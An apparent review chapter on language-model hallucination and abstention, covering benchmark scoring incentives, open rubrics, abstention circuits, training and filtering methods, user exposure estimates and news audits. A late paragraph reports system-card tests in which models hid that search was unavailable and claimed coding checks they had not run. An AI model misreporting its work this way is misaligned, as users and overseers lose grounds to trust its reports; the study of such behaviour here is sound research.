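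A model's design can cause errors. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction, even though the first sentence should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it was trained on.

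All of this applies to models straight after pretraining. Companies then train them further, partly to reduce errors. The rest of the argument is a proposed explanation of why models still guess after this training.

### What the tests reward

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so even a one-in-365 guess at a date scores better on average than "I don't know".

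Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so a guess that contains errors can still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

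Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten, also reports how well calibrated a model is, but calibration doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence in each answer would be perfectly calibrated.

The review is more than a year old, and at least one prominent ranking now gives some credit for abstaining. The Intelligence Index, the general ranking by Artificial Analysis, combines nine tests. One of them, AA-Omniscience, contributes 10% of the index through accuracy and 5% through a low conditional hallucination rate. Ignoring partly correct answers, these weights mean that one more answer raises the index only if its chance of being right exceeds

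1 / (2(1 − A) + 1 − h)

where A is the model's accuracy and h its conditional hallucination rate. For a model with 60% accuracy and a conditional rate of 20%, the threshold is about 63%. The other eight tests make up 85% of the index, and their published scoring rules offer no credit for declining.

The claim that developers optimise for such scores has the least evidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI report results on many of the same tests when they release models. This shows the companies advertise the scores, but not that they would reject a more cautious version of a model because it scored lower. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI and may have seen such decisions, though they describe none.

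More direct evidence comes from the Tülu 3 models in AbstentionBench, which abstained less after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This training rewarded correct answers but not "I don't know", so it could discourage abstention without any influence from leaderboards.

### When an answer is worth the risk

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k) (see the section on measurement). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points therefore set the threshold at 50%, 75% and 90%.

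The same rule can be written as a reward for abstaining. Adding k to every score and dividing by 1 + k gives 1 point for a right answer, k/(1 + k) for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. An exam that gives 75% credit for a blank answer therefore creates the same incentive as one that deducts three points for a wrong answer.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. They argue that no single hidden penalty suits every question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. Students usually know how an exam will be marked, but a model that isn't told the penalty has to guess how cautious to be.

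### Experiments with open rubrics

One comparison uses SimpleQA and two of OpenAI's smaller models.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini when the prompt contains only the question, but GPT-5-mini overtakes it when the models are told that only right answers earn credit and are asked for a best guess. So GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the question alone was due to caution, not a lack of knowledge.

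When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, these figures suggest that abstaining had prevented nearly ten wrong answers for every right one.

The main experiment tests whether a rubric would encourage developers to adopt a consistency check that reduces errors. A model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues ran this check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models, first without a rubric. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

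| | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have reason to reject it.

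With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the check improved every model's average score, even though the models hadn't seen the penalty in this case. GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

Stating the penalty also made the models better at deciding whether to answer. Without the check, adding the rubric to the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, but Gemini 3 Pro's by only 0.03.

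Kalai and colleagues also report that, under an open rubric with no penalty, the check raises accuracy by one or two points instead of lowering it. But the check was different in this condition. They told the model never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead of withholding both when they disagreed. The result shows that choosing between two answers helps slightly, but it doesn't show that a model can withhold doubtful answers without losing some right ones.

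Larger penalties showed that the models were overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still answered too often.

### Objections to the proposal

Users rarely say how much a wrong answer would harm them, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rubric have the advantage of being closer to ordinary use. If tests state the rubric, a model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions points and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. A test with a hidden penalty suited to each question could also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, though its designers would first have to quantify the harm.

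The threshold rule also works only if the model has a good estimate of its chance of being right. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answers that are right half the time. With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, it will answer, because 80% is above the 75% threshold, and lose an average of one point per question. The penalty gives developers a reason to fix the model's confidence but not a method for doing so. Poor confidence estimates may explain the negative scores at high penalties, or the models may have misapplied the rule.

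Scoring every reply as right, wrong or withheld has no category for hedged answers such as "I think it opened in 1847". Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple and say that tests should eventually handle hedged answers.

Incentives also can't explain why developers who face the same leaderboards produce such different models. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in April 2026, GPT-5.5 had a conditional hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The pressure to guess may be real, but developers evidently have a lot of freedom in how they respond to it.

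### Circuits for answering and abstaining

In 2025, Anthropic reported finding a circuit, a group of connected internal features, that by default leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to say it can't answer. When a question contains a familiar name, other features suppress this circuit and the model answers. Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the suppressing features while asking about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, and it answered that he played chess.

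The same thing could happen without any intervention if a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model doesn't know the fact. That would fit Fan and colleagues' finding that models gave more false answers about obscure real things than about invented ones.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used questions with no definite answer, questions whose accompanying text lacks the information needed to answer them, and answerable questions for comparison.

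Before a model writes its first token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write. Nguyen and colleagues separated the tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know" from all the others, and defined

margin = (highest logit among answering tokens) − (highest logit among abstaining tokens)

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually higher for answerable questions than unanswerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. But the margin was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model.

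To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached a dial to every attention head, which carries information between tokens, and to every MLP sublayer, which processes the information at each token. A dial set to 0 switches its part off, and a dial set to 1 leaves it unchanged. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One version of the training also pushed every dial towards 1, and another towards 0.

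Commitment-promoting parts are those that stayed on despite the push towards 0, and abstention-promoting parts are those that stayed off despite the push towards 1. Together they made up 2% to 12% of each model's parts. The commitment-promoting parts tended to be in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model first builds a tendency to answer, and the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

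They tested this by amplifying each group. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting parts by up to three reduced the rate of answers to unanswerable questions by about 10 percentage points, but raised the rate of mistaken abstentions on answerable questions by about the same amount. Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts had the opposite effect, and at ten times their normal strength it nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions. Even with the abstention-promoting parts at a thousand times their normal strength, the model answered many unanswerable questions.

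Removing the commitment-promoting parts changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made the models more cautious. The models also became much worse at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. These parts therefore seem to carry information about whether a question can be answered, and "commitment-promoting" is at best an incomplete description of them.

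The model seems to lose some of that information when it combines its parts' contributions into a single margin. A small classifier that read the contributions separately made the right choice between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than deciding by the sign of the margin.

The two accounts differ on what a model does by default. In Anthropic's account, Claude declines unless something familiar overrides the circuit that makes it decline, while Nguyen and colleagues describe an early tendency to answer and a late correction. Both could be right, because the models and questions differed. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, so they can't explain why a model gives the wrong year for a lighthouse whose opening date is on record. Because the experiments tested only finished models, they also can't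 show whether training that rewards guessing weakened the late correction.

### How far the rates have moved

Results on AA-Omniscience changed substantially within a year. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from Jackson and colleagues, and the later ones from Artificial Analysis.

| Model and date | Version | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
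| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 1 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), November 2026 | 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), November 2026 | 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), November 2026 | 1.1 | below about 49% | 4% | 2% to 4% |

(The overall error rates are calculated from the other figures. Fable's conditional rate and Carbon's accuracy follow from their published net scores of 46 and 54. Argon's accuracy is an upper limit, because its net score was not among the top three.)

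GPT-5.5 gave fewer false answers than GPT-5, about 37 per hundred questions instead of 49, because it answered more questions correctly. When it didn't have the correct answer, though, it guessed slightly more often than GPT-5 did.

The two Gemini 4 models had much lower conditional rates. Argon had the lowest, at 4%, but Carbon is probably more useful on these questions because, per hundred questions, it gave roughly ten or more extra right answers and at most about three extra wrong ones.

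Carbon's combination of a low rate with high accuracy is new, though low rates alone are not. In June 2026, the lowest rate on the original test was 1%, which Artificial Analysis recorded for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The question set changed between the two versions, so the fall from 81% to 4% is not an exact measure of progress. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Removing easy questions should barely affect the conditional rate, which excludes right answers. The new questions and the new grading model could affect it, though probably not by enough to explain most of the fall.

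The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, still guesses often. Per hundred questions, it gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. It would therefore score higher than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports a similar trade-off between two of its models. On questions answered without outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. As with Fable and Carbon, which model is better depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

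## Methods that make a model withhold doubtful answers, and what they cost

A developer who wants fewer false answers can train a model to say "I don't know", use separate software to withhold low-confidence answers, or instruct the model to decline when it lacks evidence. Each method also withholds some right answers, because no known signal separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

### Comparing methods at equal coverage

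A model can lower its overall error rate by withholding answers at random, which takes no skill. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with two hypothetical models.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Right among attempted answers | 99% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 4.95% | 72% |
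| Overall error rate | 0.05% | 8% |

The cautious model has the lower error rate and the bold one has the higher accuracy, but neither figure shows which is better at choosing what to withhold. If the bold model gave only the 5% of answers it was most confident in, it might also get 99% of them right. A fair comparison therefore requires measuring both methods' error rates on attempted answers at the same coverage. This is easy when one method uses a confidence threshold, since researchers can adjust it until the two methods' coverage matches.

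### Training a model to say it is unsure

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early training method in *R-Tuning*. They asked a model questions with known answers and noted which ones it got right. They then fine-tuned it to give the reference answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if it had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. For example, a model that had wrongly answered 1847 for the Harle lighthouse would train on "1874. I am unsure." A developer can then treat "unsure" answers from the trained model as abstentions.

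On three sets of unanswerable questions, the trained models declined to answer 87% to 99% of the time, while models given ordinary fine-tuning declined at most 35% of the time. These figures cover only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

In a recent comparison, R-Tuning did worse than a method that needs no training, which withholds the answers on which repeated samples disagree most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested both on three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions and having both methods answer the same share of them. On average, 29.0% of the answers given were wrong with R-Tuning, compared with 23.6% with the other method.

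### Rewarding "I don't know"

Newer methods use reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r points for abstaining. Under the confidence threshold rule from the previous section, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above (1 + r) / 2.

The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options. The researchers added a fifth, "I don't know", which was also available to the untrained models in the table.

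| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 45% / 49% / 7% | 65% / 27% / 7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing right among four options, so abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, and neither model abstained. When the reward is 0.3, Granite abstained on everything. Without the option to abstain, it got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering them all would earn an average of about −0.06 points, compared with 0.3 for never answering. Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering everything would earn it 0.35, slightly more than never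 answering. Granite would have scored higher by answering only the questions it was likely to get right, but the training did not teach it to identify them.

Compared with the untrained model, Qwen trained with the reward of 0.3 gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and about 17 fewer right ones. With a reward of zero, it gave about ten fewer right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. These figures are rough because the test had only about 100 questions.

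On competition maths, training with a reward of −0.25 cut Granite's wrong answers from 54% to 34% because the model solved more problems, but it never abstained. Jha and colleagues suggest that it tried "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce that response. They therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

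The paper describes the method as halving errors for a loss of about ten points in accuracy, which is correct compared with the untrained model. Compared with the version that had only reinforcement learning, the method gave 31 fewer right answers per hundred problems and only 8 fewer wrong ones.

### How a penalty can silence a model

Granite's collapse fits an explanation by Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose the model answers a question with probability p, which rises and falls with an internal score v. Training normally includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model, whose score was v₀. If answering earns m points on average, each training step changes v in proportion to

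p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

When wrong answers are common and heavily penalized, m is negative on average and v falls. The second term in the brackets should pull v back towards v₀, but the factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms, and it shrinks from 0.25 when p is 50% to about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore barely responds to either the reward or the pull towards v₀. It answers fewer easy questions as well as fewer hard ones, because part of the tendency to answer is common to all questions. Meanwhile the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which a developer could mistake for progress.

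Che and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia in which answering everything lost points. On 500 separate questions that the model knew well, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer those questions, it still got 94% to 97% right. When they removed the effect of the hard questions' rewards, the median stayed at 100%. A larger Qwen model, which they trained only once, stopped answering just as fast, then began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

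The experiment used a mixture built to meet the conditions for collapse, and the model had to choose between answering and abstaining in its first token. Neither is necessarily true of a company's training, so the experiment shows that collapse can happen but not how often it does.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method described in the section on reasoning, can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. It scores each attempt against others on the same question. If seven of eight attempts abstain and one is wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. A developer who chose 9 points to get a threshold of 90% would then train the model towards a threshold of 50%.

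Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and report its confidence c separately. Software withholds low-confidence answers only once the model is in use. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term is smallest on average when c matches the true chance of being right. The weight α must be greater than 1 and was set to 2. Without the αY term, a model could get the maximum score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. In the small model, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a simple classifier that read the model's activations, so the results don't show that the model could state it in words.

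### Semantic entropy

Withholding answers after the model has written them requires a confidence score. Token probabilities are a poor one, partly because they are spread over different wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in Nature in 2024, measures disagreement between meanings instead. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. Ask the model the same question K times, with some randomness in the sampling.
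2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if a language model trained to judge implication finds that each implies the other.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. Calculate H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Suppose that, of ten answers about the Harle lighthouse, five give 1847 in various wordings, four give 1874 and one gives 1868. Then H is about 0.94. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.3 if all ten gave different years. The software withholds the answer if H is above a chosen threshold.

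This catches answers that the model makes up afresh each time, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls confabulations and treats as only one kind of hallucination. A model that has firmly learned the wrong date will give that date all ten times, so the score will be 0. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers very little even when they are uncertain.

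The method also takes five to ten times as much computation, Kossen, Han and colleagues report in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024). They trained simple classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations during a single answer, which adds almost no computation.

### Fewer errors through better answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that abstention training can reduce errors in two ways, by changing answers and by withholding them. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold and abstention training each withhold 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. The threshold doesn't change the other 70 answers, so 16 of them are wrong, or 23%. Training might also correct six of those wrong answers and make two right ones wrong, which leaves 12 errors, or 17%. The trained model has a lower error rate, but it is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

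They looked for this pattern in TruthRL, which, like Jha and colleagues' method, uses separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Across three models and three sets of questions, they compared it with using a score threshold to withhold the untrained model's answers, set so that both methods answered the same share of questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the untrained model had got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those withheld by semantic entropy and 59.5% of those withheld by average token probability. TruthRL and semantic entropy were therefore about equally good at choosing what to withhold, and TruthRL's advantage came from better answers to the remaining questions.

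This led to TAPS, short for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". TAPS first trains the model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then applies a threshold to its answers. The table gives averages at the coverage that TruthRL reached with a reward of zero for abstaining.

| Method | Wrong among attempted answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, semantic entropy | 31.3% |
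| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| TAPS, semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| TAPS, probe | 26.0% |

The probe, which reads the model's activations, must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong but adds little computation afterwards. Against three versions of TruthRL, TAPS with the probe had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average lead of 1.5 points came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. On the other two models it was 0.3 points worse, so the two methods seem to perform about equally well.

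TAPS has a clearer advantage in control, because a developer can change its coverage by moving the threshold. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstention from −0.5 to 0.5 moved its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. In another experiment, coverage was nearly complete at a reward of −1, fell abruptly at −0.9 and changed little at higher rewards. Jha and colleagues, by contrast, call the reward a direct control, and their models' coverage varied widely with it. Their multiple-choice format, in which "I don't know" was a fifth option, may explain some of the difference.

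These experiments also show how many correct answers are lost through abstention. On average, TruthRL declined about 44 of every hundred questions, including about 6 that the untrained model had answered correctly. That loss ranged from about 3 to 9 per hundred questions. Semantic entropy withheld nearly the same number of correct answers.

### Instructions and outside gates

Developers who can't retrain a model or read its activations can still change its instructions and filter its output. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined the two. The filter, or gate, uses three scores between 0 and 1. A is the agreement among three answers to the question, P is the overlap between answers to the original question and a reworded one, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if

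1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

The composite method also instructs the model to abstain when there isn't enough evidence, and withholds the answer if either the model abstains or the gate rejects it. Hintsanen tested it on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions. Ten questions had an answer in the supplied text, and the other 40 had missing, irrelevant or contradictory evidence, or came with pressure to answer confidently.

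| False answers, as a share of all questions | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that neither the instruction nor the gate is sufficient alone. But adding the gate to the instruction brought no improvement for the two stronger models, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it removed one error in fifty. Alone, the gate let through seven of ten answers to questions with contradictory sources, at least for the stronger models. These models picked one source and kept to it, so their answers were consistent and matched the text.

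The instruction made each of the two stronger models decline one of the ten answerable questions (10%). With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Adding the gate can't recover the declined answers, because the composite withholds any answer that either part rejects.

A second test used 100 questions that invite common misconceptions, with no supporting text. It counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so it measured compliance with a rule against answering without a source. GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62 questions with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the gate. The test also favored the gate, because C is always 0 without a text, so an answer passed only if A and P totaled at least 1.35 out of 2.

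Hintsanen estimates that the composite makes 22 calls to the model per question, which could suit medical or legal work but is too expensive for casual conversation.

### When models abstain on half the questions

Some released models often abstain without any added method. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions about people, businesses, paintings and other subjects picked at random from Wikidata, a public database. Each question asked for a short overview and three specific facts. Open-weight gpt-oss-20b declined 55.9% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.4%.

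Robertson and colleagues warn that abstaining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness. Abstention rates alone don't show how many correct answers the model withheld.

A model that abstains often can still get many of its remaining answers wrong. An automated check compared each overview with the subject's Wikipedia description. It rejected 49.6% of the answers from gpt-oss-20b but only 7.7% of those from GPT-5 mini, although the two models abstained at similar rates. The full GPT-5 abstained on only 10.1% of the questions, and the check rejected 8.2% of its answers. A model that knows more can therefore answer far more questions with about the same error rate.

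The scoring favours abstention for low-scoring models. An abstention earns one of three possible points, so a model that always declined would score about 33% before any difficulty adjustment. Six of the 25 models scored less than that.

### Does abstention carry over to other questions?

Zhang, Diao and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that transfers between tasks. To check this, they trained models on half the subjects in a set of questions and tested them on the other half. They measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are right. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons on new subjects. It raised the largest model's score from 64.1% to 77.3% on one set, but lowered a smaller model's from 78.1% to 74.6%. Models trained with R-Tuning on five datasets also did better than ordinary fine-tuned ones on a sixth.

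This is evidence that some of the ability to rank answers carries over to new questions, but it doesn't show that the same threshold would work on them. A model could rank every right answer about medicine above every wrong one and still withhold most of the right ones, if its confidence were lower there than on the questions used to set the threshold.

The later studies don't establish whether a threshold set on one kind of question works on another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same set of questions, and Jha and colleagues found that the best reward differed between models and between medicine and maths. Abstention recall also varied widely across the question sets in AbstentionBench, which is further reason to doubt that a threshold would carry over. A developer who sets a threshold on trivia would therefore need to measure coverage and errors again before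 using it for medical questions.

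## How many wrong answers reach users and are believed

A wrong first answer misleads somebody only if it gets through several stages. The model may repair it or withhold it, and if it does neither, the user may still notice the mistake. User exposure is the number of false answers that reach users, together with the number that users then rely on. The stages multiply:

wrong answers shown = N × [(1 − A)(1 − R) + AH] × (1 − w)

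wrong answers believed = wrong answers shown × (1 − d)

N is the number of questions, A is the first-pass accuracy, R is the recovery rate and H is the harm rate. The model or its software withholds a share w of wrong answers, and users detect a share d of the remaining wrong answers.

### A worked case of 1,000 questions

Suppose users ask a model 1,000 questions and it gets 600 right at first. Revision corrects 20% of the wrong answers and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. A filter withholds 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

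| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Revision | 650 | 350 | 0 |
| Filter | 540 | 120 | 340 |
| Revision, then filter | 585 | 105 | 310 |

Revision corrects 80 wrong answers and makes 30 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 50 right answers. The filter removes 280 wrong answers and 60 right ones. If a right answer earns one point, revision alone scores higher than the filter alone only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point.

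The rates are invented, but researchers have measured similar ones. On the hard reasoning tasks of BBEH, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 22% of its wrong answers and changed 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5 withheld about 68% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. These figures come from different models and questions, so no single system is known to achieve both sets of rates.

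The bottom row assumes that the filter works as well on revised answers as on first ones. It may not, because both methods probably do best on the same errors, the ones the model is unsure about. Suppose the filter would have caught all 80 of the errors that revision repairs. Revision then fixes none of the 120 errors that the filter misses, and the filter also misses 9 of the 30 errors that revision introduces. Users see 129 wrong answers, compared with 120 with the filter alone. Using the filter alone shows users fewer wrong answers whenever the filter would catch less than about 66% of the errors in revised answers. Revising first would still give users 45 more right answers, a net gain unless each wrong answer loses more than five points.

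The ranking can also change depending on how many wrong answers users catch. If users catch 20% of the 400 wrong first answers, they believe the other 320. Suppose revision reduces the wrong answers to 350 but also adds a line such as "I have double-checked this date", and users who read it catch only 5% of the wrong answers. They would then believe about 332 wrong answers, more than they would have believed without revision.

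Users may look elsewhere for answers to the questions the filter withholds. If they do this for all 340 and get wrong answers to 20% of them, they will see 68 more errors, bringing the filter's total to 188. That is still far below the 350 they would see with revision alone.

### OpenAI's tests on real conversations

An error rate for everyday conversations would show how many wrong answers users see. The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) can't provide that rate, because it uses only ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details from these conversations and measured how often a newer model's reply contained any error, and how often it repeated the flagged one.

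Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors. OpenAI warns that the rates in its charts should be much higher than those in production, since the sample consists of conversations that had already gone wrong. Its description of the test doesn't identify the grader.

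Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test leaves out the ones they believe. It may also favour new models. If many of the flagged replies came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test over-represents Sol's particular weaknesses, and a different model of equal ability would do better on it.

AIGazine, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports the share of false claims and the share of replies with a major error for some older models. It says that the prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations and that an AI model with web access graded the replies. The figures are second-hand, so they are best treated as a rough guide.

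| | False claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

On these figures, more than 99% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were true, but about 5.8% of its replies contained a major error. AIGazine describes the improvement as 30% to 40%. The share of replies with a major error was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's, but only 21% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5.

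A reply can also mislead users about how much work the model did. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the final replies that didn't admit this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it about ten times as often as Astra. In a test on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had not made. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the instructions that discourage such behaviour in its own products, so neither test shows how often this happens in ordinary use. False reports still matter because users who believe that the model has searched or tested something have less reason to check its answer.

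### Audits of news and civic answers

Outside auditors see roughly the same answers as users, after any hidden correction or abstention. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. According to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*, journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%.

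The 20% figure is the most relevant for counting false answers. One assistant accounts for much of the 45%, as the breakdown in Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) shows.

| | Significant problem | Sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The other three assistants average 34%. Sourcing problems include answers that give no source, though such answers can still be true. In one factual error, Perplexity claimed that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law neither bans nor regulates it.

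The study is a year old, and all four companies have changed their products since. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which reports the EBU's demand for enforceable accountability from AI companies, still cited the study's figures in July 2026. The EBU has an interest in the matter because it objects to these companies placing themselves between newsrooms and their audiences. Its members' journalists also graded the answers.

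In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a newer audit. Researchers put 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the replies by hand against prepared answers for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, how current the information was, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

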